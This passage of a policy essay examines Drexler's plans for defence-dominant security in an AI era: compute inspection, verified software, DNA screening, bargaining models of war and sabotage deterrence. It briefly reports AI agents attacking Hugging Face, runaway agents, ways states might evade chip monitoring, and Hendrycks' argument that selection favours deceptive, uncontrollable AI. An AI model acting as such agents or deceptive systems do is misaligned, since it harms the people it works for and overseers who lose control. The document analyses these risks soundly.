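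The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection against states such as North Korea. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as Russia's answer, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a gliding warhead that can manoeuvre in flight.

President Trump's Golden Dome plan of 2025 is more ambitious, because he wants it to stop Russian and Chinese missiles too. He put the cost at $175 billion and said the system would be working in about three years. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, most of which would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Todd Harrison, a defence analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, estimated that keeping one always within reach of a single missile would take about 950 interceptors. Ten missiles launched together would require roughly ten times as many.

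China urged the United States to abandon the plan, and in a joint statement in May 2025 China and Russia described it as deeply destabilising. Later that month the Kremlin's spokesman was milder, saying the plan was a matter for the United States but also a reason to resume arms talks. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, which makes it easier for Russia to respond to a shield by adding warheads.

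Drexler proposes that rivals coordinate their defences and accept lasting limits on attack forces. The order of these steps matters. In the example of 1,000 warheads, a one-sided shield is destabilising if it can stop at least 150 warheads but fewer than 1,000, because its owner is then safe only if it strikes first. If both countries first cut their forces to 100 warheads, the dangerous range shrinks to between 15 and 100. AI-run factories might build enough interceptors to cross that range in weeks. But a shield against nuclear weapons has to be almost perfect, since one that stops 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads still lets ten through.

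### What an inspector would see

Governments will accept limits on attack forces only if they can check that their rivals comply, but no government wants to show a rival everything. Drexler addresses this problem in *Security without dystopia* (2024) with structured transparency, under which an inspection reveals only the facts that the parties have agreed to share.

Arms inspectors have identified missiles without opening them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

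Suppose state A promises state B that it will not train any AI model that needs more than a million chip-hours of computing. In one month, power meters show that a data centre with 10,000 chips has done about seven million chip-hours of work. State A declares 7,000 jobs of 1,000 chip-hours each, all of them permitted. Inspectors could choose 30 jobs at random and rerun them on a separate machine, which both states have examined, to check whether they match the declaration.

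If state A had hidden a forbidden training run of a million chip-hours, 1,000 of the 7,000 declared jobs would be false. The chance that all 30 checks would miss them is (6/7)³⁰, or about 1 per cent.

| Information | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Total computing work in the month | Inspectors from both states |
| Whether the 30 jobs matched the declaration | Inspectors from both states |
| Code, data and models used in the 30 jobs | The checking machine, which then erases them |
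| Details of the other 6,970 jobs | Nobody outside the data centre |

State B learns whether state A is keeping its promise, and state A keeps its models and its customers' data secret. But both have to trust the meters and the checking machine, and be sure that there is no second data centre.

Some facts should stay secret for everybody's sake. Drexler calls this "tailored opacity". Inspectors can safely count a country's missile submarines, but if they also published the submarines' positions, a rival might be able to destroy them all in a first strike.

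### What researchers have built

Governments don't yet have reliable technical means of running such an inspection against a state that is determined to cheat. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. These need little new technology, but they may fail if only a few loyal people know about the cheating. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that read traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating state could evade these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

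Using several methods would help if they are independent. Three independent methods, each with a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation, would together have a 97 per cent chance. The benefit would be smaller if the same corrupt official could defeat all three.

Researchers in 2026 have worked on individual parts of the problem. Vendors already sell chips that can prove to a cloud customer what software the chips are running. But a government can take its own chips apart, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between commercial security and security against a state as still substantial, though narrowing. It also discusses proposals to let a large training run start only if several parties approve it with cryptographic keys, but nobody has built a prototype.

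*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, so that inspectors can look for undeclared work. The record would not show whether the work was allowed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. A related set of recordings includes periods of training hidden among work that the operator had declared as answering users' requests. These experimental data are useful, but monitoring one chip in a cooperative laboratory is much easier than monitoring thousands in a rival's building.

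Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating chips and checking how their owners use them as separate problems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers the tracking of specialised AI chips but leaves out ordinary consumer graphics chips, which someone breaking an agreement might try to use instead. It assesses only technical feasibility, not questions of law, commerce and sovereignty, which could stop a treaty even if all the equipment worked.

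Ferguson thinks reliable verification of an AI treaty is nearly impossible, because states can easily hide or falsify software and training data. He adds that inspections would give states a chance to spy. He has a financial interest in the question, since he invests in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, but the espionage objection is serious, because a device that can read the traffic inside a rival's data centre would be an ideal place for a spy to hide something. His point about software is weaker, because many proposed checks measure chips and electricity, which are harder to fake than files.

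Even perfect inspection would show only that a state had obeyed the rule. Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to work out whether a limit on, say, the size of training runs prevents the danger. The neutron test worked because the treaty banned a particular missile. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, no comparable test can detect a harmful result from an AI system before it happens.

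### Weapons that change after inspection

Inspection gives less lasting assurance about drones and AI models than about tanks, whose function is unlikely to change within a month. The owner of a drone that guards a city can turn it into an attack drone as soon as new software is installed, and the owner of an AI model that looks for weaknesses in computer networks can ask it to repair them one day and exploit them the next.

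Drexler writes about "precisely constrained" defensive weapons, and physical limits are the most convincing constraints. Jervis described a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. An interceptor with a range of 20 kilometres, based 300 kilometres from the border, seems to fit that description as long as it stays there. A short range is therefore reassuring only if inspectors can also see where the weapons are. Ukraine showed how short-range weapons can be moved close to distant targets in June 2025, when it hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers at their bases.

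States could instead lock the software so that a weapon would accept an update only if both sides approved it. This would stop secret changes, but it would also delay urgent repairs and give each side a veto over the other's defences. A state facing a new kind of attack might need its attacker's approval to update its interceptors.

Even a weapon that stays purely defensive can help an aggressor. In 1973 Egypt used air defences to protect its troops as they attacked Israeli forces. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that the countries of central Europe would change their policies once new German forts kept France from coming to their aid. Drexler's plan needs limits on attack forces as well as strong defences, because a state with perfect defences and a large attack force would be free to threaten everyone else.

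### Proven software and AI hackers

Drexler makes his boldest claim for defence about software. In the 2019 report he cites seL4, the core of a small operating system, as evidence that practical software can have security guarantees that are "mathematically provable, hence unhackable". In 2009 seL4's developers completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of code match their specification exactly. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later used seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Expert hackers who were allowed to start from inside one of the helicopter's less important systems could not reach the flight controls.

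The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, proving 30 million lines of code, fewer than the Linux kernel contains, would take about 69,000 person-years. In a June 2024 essay, Drexler asks what would happen if people could develop flawless software "easily, quickly, and at scale". AI could make this possible by writing most of the proofs.

"Unhackable" is still too strong a word for verified software. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and in 2018 researchers revealed flaws in most modern processors that could let one program read another's secrets. A proof also can't protect a company whose employee gives away a password.

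So far, AI has had more effect on finding flaws in ordinary software. In a DARPA competition that ended in August 2025, the finalists' AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and repaired 43. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. Attacks on real systems followed the next year, including one on Hugging Face. These attacks show that AI can attack ordinary software without a person directing each step, but they provide little evidence about proven software, which few organisations use.

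Finding flaws also helps defenders, who can repair them before an attacker uses them. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, and its owner's AI finds and repairs 180. Most of the flaws that an attacker with the same AI could find are then gone, but an attacker with a better AI may find some of the remaining 20. The owner of ordinary software therefore needs AI about as good as the attacker's, and has to install repairs quickly. Proven software is protected against the attacks its proof covers, regardless of who has the better AI.

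### A reason to build faster?

AI companies can argue that they need to move quickly to match attackers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the need for defences against other AI was the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wants such models to secure infrastructure, protect against rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. But he also warned that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness", and said that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd once one takes the stakes seriously.

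The argument is good if others will soon have equally dangerous models whatever OpenAI does. It is weaker for a company that is already ahead, because the most capable attacker may be its own model, either stolen or out of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were OpenAI's. Faster training also gives hospitals and power companies less time to repair their systems before the next model appears.

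A rival government also can't see whether a laboratory is training a model to repair flaws or to exploit them. It may therefore speed up its own programme, even if everyone at OpenAI shares Pachocki's intentions. This is the security dilemma again, and the most useful response would be to deploy defensive results quickly. A laboratory that finds a flaw in software used worldwide and helps repair it everywhere makes its rivals safer too.

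### Defence against engineered disease

In biology, the attacker has a larger advantage. A virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to design, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A small rogue group has signed no treaty and may not fear retaliation.

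One defence is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious ones. Screening is needed because viruses can be built from ordered DNA. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 using DNA they had ordered by mail.

Screening has been easy to evade. In a test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 companies supplied disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. After developers improved the programs, they caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

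Even that might not be enough. If a screen misses 3 per cent of dangerous orders, and an attacker tries ten companies that don't share information, the chance that at least one order gets through is 26 per cent. If one company doesn't screen at all, the attacker only needs to find it. The attacker's odds get worse if companies report suspicious orders to one another and to the police, because the first refusal could then lead to an arrest.

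In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler replies that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." Even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it had begun, he writes, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. But "properly positioned" here means access to every DNA synthesiser in the world, including benchtop machines. Drexler acknowledges that this immediately suggests dystopian prospects.

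Some biological defences need no monitoring. Good masks, filtered air and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps work against many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones, and they can't hurt a neighbour. They suit Drexler's argument because they mainly need cheap production on a huge scale. They could still protect a state that was planning a biological attack, and they would do little against diseases that spread through food or insects.

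### Who controls the monitors?

Somebody would have to inspect every large data centre and DNA laboratory, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power if nobody restrains it. They suggest limiting it to the largest uses of AI chips, keeping the data confidential and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Inspectors would check only uses that run thousands of chips for months, which would leave most people and companies alone. The monitoring of gene synthesis that Drexler proposes could not be limited to the largest users, because a small laboratory may be enough to make a dangerous virus.

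The danger is greatest if one system can both detect and punish violations. An agency that could shut down any data centre in the world would come close to being the single controller that Drexler wants to avoid, and anyone who took over the agency would inherit its power. An agency that could only report violations would be much less dangerous, but states would then have to respond to its reports themselves.

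Shared control reduces this risk, but how much depends on how many governments must agree. If any three of five governments could order a shutdown, three allies could use the system against the other two. If all five had to agree, no government would vote to shut down its own data centres. If there were only two leading AI powers and the system needed approval from both, it could not act against either. Each would have to treat a failed inspection as a warning and rely on its own defences. Both powers would stay independent, but smaller countries would have to accept inspections under rules that the two could set.

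## What happens before abundance arrives?

The verified defences in Drexler's argument do not exist yet, and neither does the growth that would make a safe share so attractive. Until both exist, rival powers have to get by while still competing, and their leaders may not believe that abundance is coming. This is the main difficulty with the fifth premise, that rivals can move from their present competition to the future Drexler describes.

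### Why defences come last

In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler accepts that nobody can predict what next year's AI systems will do. But he expects the most important capabilities to arrive in a fairly definite order:

1. Provably secure software comes first, because AI is already improving quickly at writing code and proving theorems.
2. Structured transparency follows, because inspectors need software they can trust.
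3. Enormous productive capacity takes longer, because manufacturing systems are harder to develop than software or networks of sensors.
4. The ability to design, deploy and adapt new systems at scale depends on that productive capacity.
5. Verifiably defensive systems in overwhelming numbers come last, because they need everything else on the list.

Drexler adds that rapid progress in AI could shorten the schedule without changing the order of events. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he writes that countries might rebuild their armed forces in years rather than decades, and perhaps in months.

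Drexler puts transparency ahead of mass production only because he thinks it is technically easier. That order is encouraging in one respect, because if inspections work before production begins, rivals can watch each other's factories from the start. But inspecting a rival's factories, unlike building one's own, also requires the rival's consent, which politics can delay for years.

The order also leaves a dangerous interval at the third and fourth steps, when a power can make attack weapons in huge numbers but neither side has the overwhelming defences of the fifth. Faster progress would shorten this interval but make any lead during it more important. A power that is six months ahead produces about 1.4 times as much as its rival if output doubles every year, and eight times as much if output doubles every two months.

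### Why a declining power might fight

War destroys wealth and lives, so both sides would usually prefer some division of the gains to fighting. In 1995, James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer was the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise. In 2006, Robert Powell showed that many explanations of war come down to this problem, which is most severe when power shifts quickly.

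Suppose a declining power would win a war today with probability 0.6, but would win one later with probability only 0.3. The winner takes everything for good, and the war destroys half of it. Today's total is 1, the later total is G, and people value a unit later at 0.9 of a unit today. (The numbers are invented.)

If the declining power fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.5 × (1 + 0.9G), which is 0.3(1 + 0.9G).

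If it waits, its rival will later have to offer only as much as a war would then be worth, which is 0.3 × 0.5 × G, or 0.15G. That is worth 0.135G today. Even if the rival also hands over all of today's total, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.135G. The declining power therefore does better by fighting when

0.3(1 + 0.9G) > 1 + 0.135G,

which is true when G is above about 5.2.

| Growth of the total (G) | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth |
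|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| 5-fold | 1.65 | 1.68 |
| 10-fold | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| 1,000-fold | 270 | 136 |

Growth makes the problem worse because the rival can compensate the declining power only out of today's total, while the declining power's loss from waiting grows with the future total. Expecting abundance might therefore lead a state that values every unit equally to go to war. Growth discouraged conflict in Drexler's model partly because each side could count on half, but in this example nobody can guarantee the declining power a share.

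Both sides would gain from an enforceable promise to share equally. With tenfold growth, the two periods together are worth 10. An equal split would give each side 5, while war would leave the declining power with an expected 3 and its rival with 2. But once the balance of power has shifted, the rival can cut the declining power's share from 50 per cent to 15, and the declining power could do no better by fighting. A declining power that foresees this may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

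Drexler wants leaders to understand how much AI could increase production. In this example, a leader has a reason to start a war if they expect the total to grow tenfold, but not if they expect it to double. So persuading leaders that abundance is coming could be dangerous unless they also have reason to believe they will keep their share.

States don't always act on this motive. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and knew it would eventually lose that advantage, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. Negotiation also failed, however. In 1946 the American government offered to give up its bombs once international controls were working, while the Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed before any controls were set up. Under either plan, one side would have had to trust the other in the meantime.

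### What would remove the motive

A strong enough fear of ruin can prevent war. Suppose the declining power regards defeat as a further loss equal to the whole later total, G, perhaps because nuclear weapons would destroy the country. It has a 0.4 chance of losing a war today, so fighting is worth 0.3(1 + 0.9G) − 0.4G = 0.3 − 0.13G. This is always less than the 1 it can have today by keeping the peace, so it will not fight at any level of growth, even if it expects to receive nothing later.

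A milder fear has the opposite effect. If defeat brings a further loss of only a tenth of the later total, the declining power will fight once growth exceeds 4.4-fold rather than 5.2-fold. The fear makes war less attractive today, but even less attractive later, when defeat is more likely, so the rival can then offer less. In this example, the further loss has to be about two-thirds of the later total to prevent war at every level of growth.

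Defences work more directly, by preserving the declining power's ability to bargain.

| Declining power's chance of winning later | Growth above which it fights now |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1-fold |
| 0.3 | 5.2-fold |
| 0.4 | 7.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 15.6-fold |
| 0.6 | It never fights |

A defence that let the declining power keep 30 per cent of the later total, whatever its rival did, would also remove the motive for war. But if the rival builds its defences first, and the declining power's later chance falls to 0.1, war becomes attractive at much lower growth. So the timing of these defences matters as much as the technology, and Drexler expects them to arrive last.

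The stronger power would have a reason to help. With tenfold growth, it would expect only 2 from war, but would have 7 if it could credibly give its rival 30 per cent. It could share defensive technology early, starting with secure software, which is easy to copy and which Drexler expects to come first. But some defensive technology also helps an attacker, so the stronger power might still refuse.

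Uncertainty about the future can reduce the motive too. A power that has a 0.6 chance of winning today, and thinks this is equally likely to rise to 0.9 or fall to 0.3, loses nothing on average by waiting. This supports Drexler's view that uncertainty favours caution. It also means inspections could do harm if they revealed which side was pulling ahead, so tailored opacity would have to hide that as well as the positions of submarines.

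### Competing now and changing course later

Drexler thinks it is unrealistic to ask governments to reverse their policies today. His late pivot lets them keep competing while other people prepare an alternative. Engineers and officials would study how quickly countries could deploy defences and inspections. Analysts would study how new dangers and opportunities might change how each country sees its interests. Experts from rival countries would also meet in unofficial talks, known as track-two dialogues, where they can explore ideas without committing their governments.

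In the scenario Drexler sketches in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, these ideas gradually spread through government institutions. Growing uncertainty then forces leaders to reconsider their strategy, and they already have detailed plans to negotiate over. AI systems help them work out the specifics quickly. Inspections make the early steps safe, new factories produce defensive systems on a large scale, and the great powers remain independent. Some of their disputes continue but no longer threaten anyone's survival.

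Drexler also has a good answer to the political opposition that disarmament usually faces. Attack and defence use much of the same technology, so governments would not have to write off what they had spent on the arms race. Weapons companies, intelligence agencies and military laboratories could have more work building and checking defences than they had before.

The timing is harder to get right. Leaders have to wait until the danger is obvious enough to discredit the old policies, but act before either side gains a commanding lead. Drexler describes the right moment as "late in the game, but before a crisis". That moment may never come, because a government might not become alarmed until it discovers that its rival is winning. In the example above, the declining power's bargaining position is strongest at the start, so every delay makes a fair settlement harder to reach.

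Drexler sees part of this danger. He accepts that a losing side might take desperate measures, and he advises anyone whose strategy requires "subjugating a nuclear superpower" to consider less risky alternatives. Preparation would help governments carry out an agreement faster, leaving less time for the balance to shift, but it would not by itself give the weaker side a reason to wait.

### Warnings and threats

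If only one government wants to change course, Drexler writes in *Coercive Cooperation*, the other may hold back because its leaders don't know that mutual defence is possible, because its military institutions are organised around winning, or because it fears that its rival will take advantage of any concession. He suggests that the willing government should pressure the other to accept an arrangement that benefits both.

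He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat is a promise to punish someone even though doing so would also hurt the person who made it. A warning states what the speaker would do anyway out of self-interest. "If you invade us, we will fight back" is a warning, and people believe it easily. "If you invade our ally, we will launch nuclear weapons" is a threat, and the enemy may doubt that anyone would risk national destruction for an ally.

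Drexler thinks the willing government can rely mostly on warnings. It can explain that an unrestrained arms race might destroy both countries, and that it will have to keep arming if its rival refuses to cooperate. These warnings are less provocative than a threat of punishment, and some of the rival's own analysts will probably agree with them. The rival may apply the same pressure in return, which Drexler welcomes.

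In the earlier example, the declining power's warning that it may fight is believable if growth is above 5.2-fold, because it would then do better by fighting than by being left behind. Such a warning is honest but can still be very dangerous. At lower growth, the same statement is a threat, because war would leave the declining power worse off.

Drexler also argues that a rival who understands that mutual security is possible, and still rejects it, shows possible hostile intent. But a refusal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a peaceful rival might also refuse for fear of a trick. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is hostile, and that a hostile rival would refuse an offer 90 per cent of the time and a peaceful one 60 per cent of the time. A refusal should then raise its estimate only to 39 per cent. If the government responds by arming much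 faster, it may confirm a peaceful rival's fears.

Coercive cooperation could overcome ignorance and bureaucratic habit, but it does little to solve the commitment problem. A rising power can press its rival into signing an agreement and still be unable to show that it will respect the agreement later.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A harsher way to get through the interval is to stop rivals from pulling ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes this under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference with training, then move to cyberattacks on power supplies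 and cooling systems, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

They present this mostly as a description of existing incentives. If a state would rather sabotage a rival's project than live under the rival's control, it is giving a warning, in Schelling's sense, when it says so. They recommend that states make the possible steps of escalation clear to one another, build large data centres away from cities, and let each other inspect them.

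Sabotage addresses the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power that causes it. A declining power that can slow its rival doesn't need to choose between war and submission. But sabotage may delay the rival only briefly. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer virus damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, and Iran soon replaced them.

Faster AI progress also gives saboteurs less time. Suppose a state has a 20 per cent chance each month of finding and disrupting a rival's project. A year-long project would escape about 7 per cent of the time, and a three-month project about 51 per cent. Sabotage may also be unlikely to succeed in Drexler's model, where progress comes from thousands of research tasks in many laboratories, because there may be no single training run that a rival could disrupt to stop progress.

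Other researchers have tried to make the idea more reliable. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that states need clear limits that a project would cross long before it reached superintelligence, because the last stages might happen too quickly for anyone to stop them. Later that year, Aaron Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted an international agreement under which the United States, China and others would restrict large training runs and track AI chips. States would rely mainly on inspection and agreed rules, with more forceful measures in reserve. Their proposal is closer to Drexler's approach, though it would hold back the technology he expects to make everyone safe.

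Deterrence by sabotage also requires each side to see the other's work clearly, but Drexler expects deep uncertainty about what rivals have built. A state that mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for dominance may attack, and its nuclear-armed victim may retaliate. Sabotage might give defences time to arrive, but it carries some risk of starting the war it was meant to prevent.

### Talks and competition in 2026

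The United States and China have begun to talk about AI while they compete, which is roughly what the early part of Drexler's scenario requires. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 came out of talks between Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier. According to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent hoped to start work on protocols for runaway AI agents and dangerous non-state groups. He blamed OpenAI's management for the July attack on Hugging Face and said AI laboratories could slow down at any time.

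Berkowitz reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November and described the September talks as the first round. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. Whether officials met on the 27th is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November was a separate event.

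The plans for the US-China dialogue are modest. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither step would limit what either country builds.

Even an alert system needs much preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests they would focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government that reports a runaway agent also reveals something about what its laboratories can do, so it may prefer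 to say nothing. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. The channel would be a useful test of whether the two governments can practise structured transparency on a very small scale.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that there were no details of what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The understanding on human control of military AI is also vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which operations would count as major.

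Meanwhile, competition has continued. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the American chip rules of 16 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to develop its own.

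In this contest, each government can see itself as the one losing ground. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that America was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. American leaders may therefore fear losing their lead, while Chinese leaders fear that export controls will widen it. Uncertainty encourages patience only if each side thinks it might gain by waiting, so both have a reason to act early if they expect delay to hurt them.

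CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports Trump's suggestion that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This would not solve the problem, because China would gain useful goods but still be behind. In terms of the earlier example, the chips would be compensation that leaves the future balance of power unchanged.

Some people want AI companies to change course before a disaster forces them to. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay urging AI researchers to leave the "default path", VOA reported. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. A country that paused alone could become the declining power, so American leaders would have more reason to accept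 a pause if they could check that China had paused too.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly mistakes with military AI would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants researchers to work out beforehand how such errors could start or widen a war. The late pivot needs this kind of preparation, and governments could fund it now without giving up anything in the race.

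So far, Trump and Xi have made promises that are either short-term or personal. The tariff truce lasts until 10 January 2027. CNA reported that Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the defences that could replace such a promise may not be ready by then.

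## Could growth and competition use up the abundance?

A settlement between two powers could outlast the leaders who signed it and still lose its value. If the number of people or digital workers who share the gains grows faster than the gains do, each gets less. This would remain a problem for Drexler's fifth premise even after the arms race ended.

### How long a thousandfold gain would last

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until income per head falls to subsistence, the minimum people need to live and raise children. For most of history he was roughly right, because better farming increased the population rather than income per head. Incomes began to rise steadily only when industrial economies grew faster than their populations.

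Suppose total resources grow by Drexler's factor of 1,000 and then stop, while the population grows by a fraction n each year. Income per head returns to its starting level after ln 1,000 / ln(1 + n) years. At 3 per cent, which is fast for a human population, that takes about 234 years. But a company could copy a digital worker as soon as it had a computer to run it on, and if copying doubled the population every year, the gain would be gone in ten years. Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2009), put the median world income at roughly five times subsistence. Falling from there to subsistence would take another 54 years at 3 per cent, or a little over two years if the population doubled annually.

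The ten-year figure is too gloomy, because digital workers also produce things. Hanson has written at length about "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, and Gizmodo reports his view that an economy of ems might double every month. Matthew Barnett's model in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) allows for this. Output is

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is machinery and W is land, which nobody can make more of. If labour and machinery both grow by a factor of m, wages change by a factor of m⁻ᶜ. With c at 0.1 (an invented value), a thousandfold increase in workers and machines raises output about 500-fold and only halves wages. Cancelling a thousandfold improvement in technology would take a century of yearly doubling.

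Energy would run out sooner. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) estimated that an emulated person 7 millimetres tall, living about 260 times faster than we do, would use about 16 watts. If a population of ten billion of them doubled every year, after about 49 years it would need all of the 10²⁶ watts of solar power that Drexler considers realistic. Further growth would then leave less energy for each person.

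In Malthus's account, wages have a floor, because people who can't afford food die and the shortage of workers then pushes wages up again. Barnett points out that digital workers remove this floor. If one of them can do a person's job on less energy than a person needs, wages can settle below the price of a human diet. In January 2025 he guessed that this had about a one-in-three chance of happening within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. Even if wages fell that far, people with other income could still live well.

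### How a small advantage takes over

Most people might choose to keep their numbers steady, but a minority that chose otherwise could undo the effect. Biologists describe this with replicator dynamics, the mathematics of how types that grow faster come to make up most of a population. If x is the share of the faster of two types, and s is the difference between their growth rates, then

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x).

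So the ratio of the faster type to the slower, x/(1 − x), grows by a factor of eˢᵗ in t years. A type that starts at 1 per cent is outnumbered 99 to 1, so it reaches half the population after ln 99 / s years. That takes about 460 years if it grows one percentage point a year faster than the other type, and about nine years if it grows 50 points faster, as copyable workers might.

Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control. Their women had nine children on average, and the sect grew even though many members left. If every child had stayed and the rest of the population had held steady, a sect that began as 1 per cent of the total population would have been almost half of it after three generations. Bostrom concluded that "Malthus would eventually be vindicated" if present social conditions were somehow frozen.

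Conditions have changed, and Hutterite families have become much smaller since the mid-twentieth century. Selection on values is slow and unreliable in humans because children often reject their parents' way of life, but a digital copy starts with exactly the values of the original.

### Why a peace treaty would not stop it

Selection can happen without a fight. Two powers, A and B, each start with half of the world's resources and sign a treaty that both keep. Both earn a return of 10 per cent a year. A spends four-tenths of its return on comfort, art and leisure and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 6 per cent. B spends only a tenth and grows by 9 per cent. The difference in growth rates, s, is 0.03, so B has 90 per cent of the total after about 73 years, the share that a successful grab would have won in Drexler's model.

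A may not mind, because by then it is about 80 times as rich as when it began. But it still has reason to worry, because B may now be strong enough to break the treaty and growth can't go on forever. Once the total stops rising, B can expand only by acquiring what A has.

The same process goes on inside each power, among families, companies and AI systems. It favours those who save more, make more copies or move first into unowned places, and a treaty against war doesn't restrict any of these activities.

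### What competition would select for

Hanson's 1994 article describes how a few people willing to be copied could change a whole labour market. If contract lawyers earned $100,000 a year and one emulated lawyer thought life would be worth living on $10,000 (the figures are invented), she would keep agreeing to new copies of herself until the wage fell to about $10,000. Most other lawyers would then have lost their jobs, although there would be more lawyers than ever. Investors would speed this up by lending to people with extreme values, who are the most likely to repay. In a 2016 critique at Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan expected the copies to come mostly from the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little private life.

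Hanson's argument also bears on Drexler's third premise, which relies on diminishing marginal utility. In a footnote, Hanson suggests that selection would favour values under which each extra unit of resources counts as much as the last, until a lineage owns almost the whole world. After thousandfold growth, an actor with such values would still be willing to gamble on slightly better than even odds. The prediction is less certain for bets that a whole lineage would win or lose together, because lineages that keep making such bets die out.

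Dan Hendrycks applied evolutionary reasoning to AI in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Evolution needs only variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and a tendency for some types to spread more than others. AI systems already meet these conditions, because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and keep those that do well. If a sales program that misleads customers earns more than an honest one, companies will install more copies of it, even if nobody wanted a dishonest one. Hendrycks feared that such pressures would produce selfish systems that people could not control. He proposed designing their motives carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

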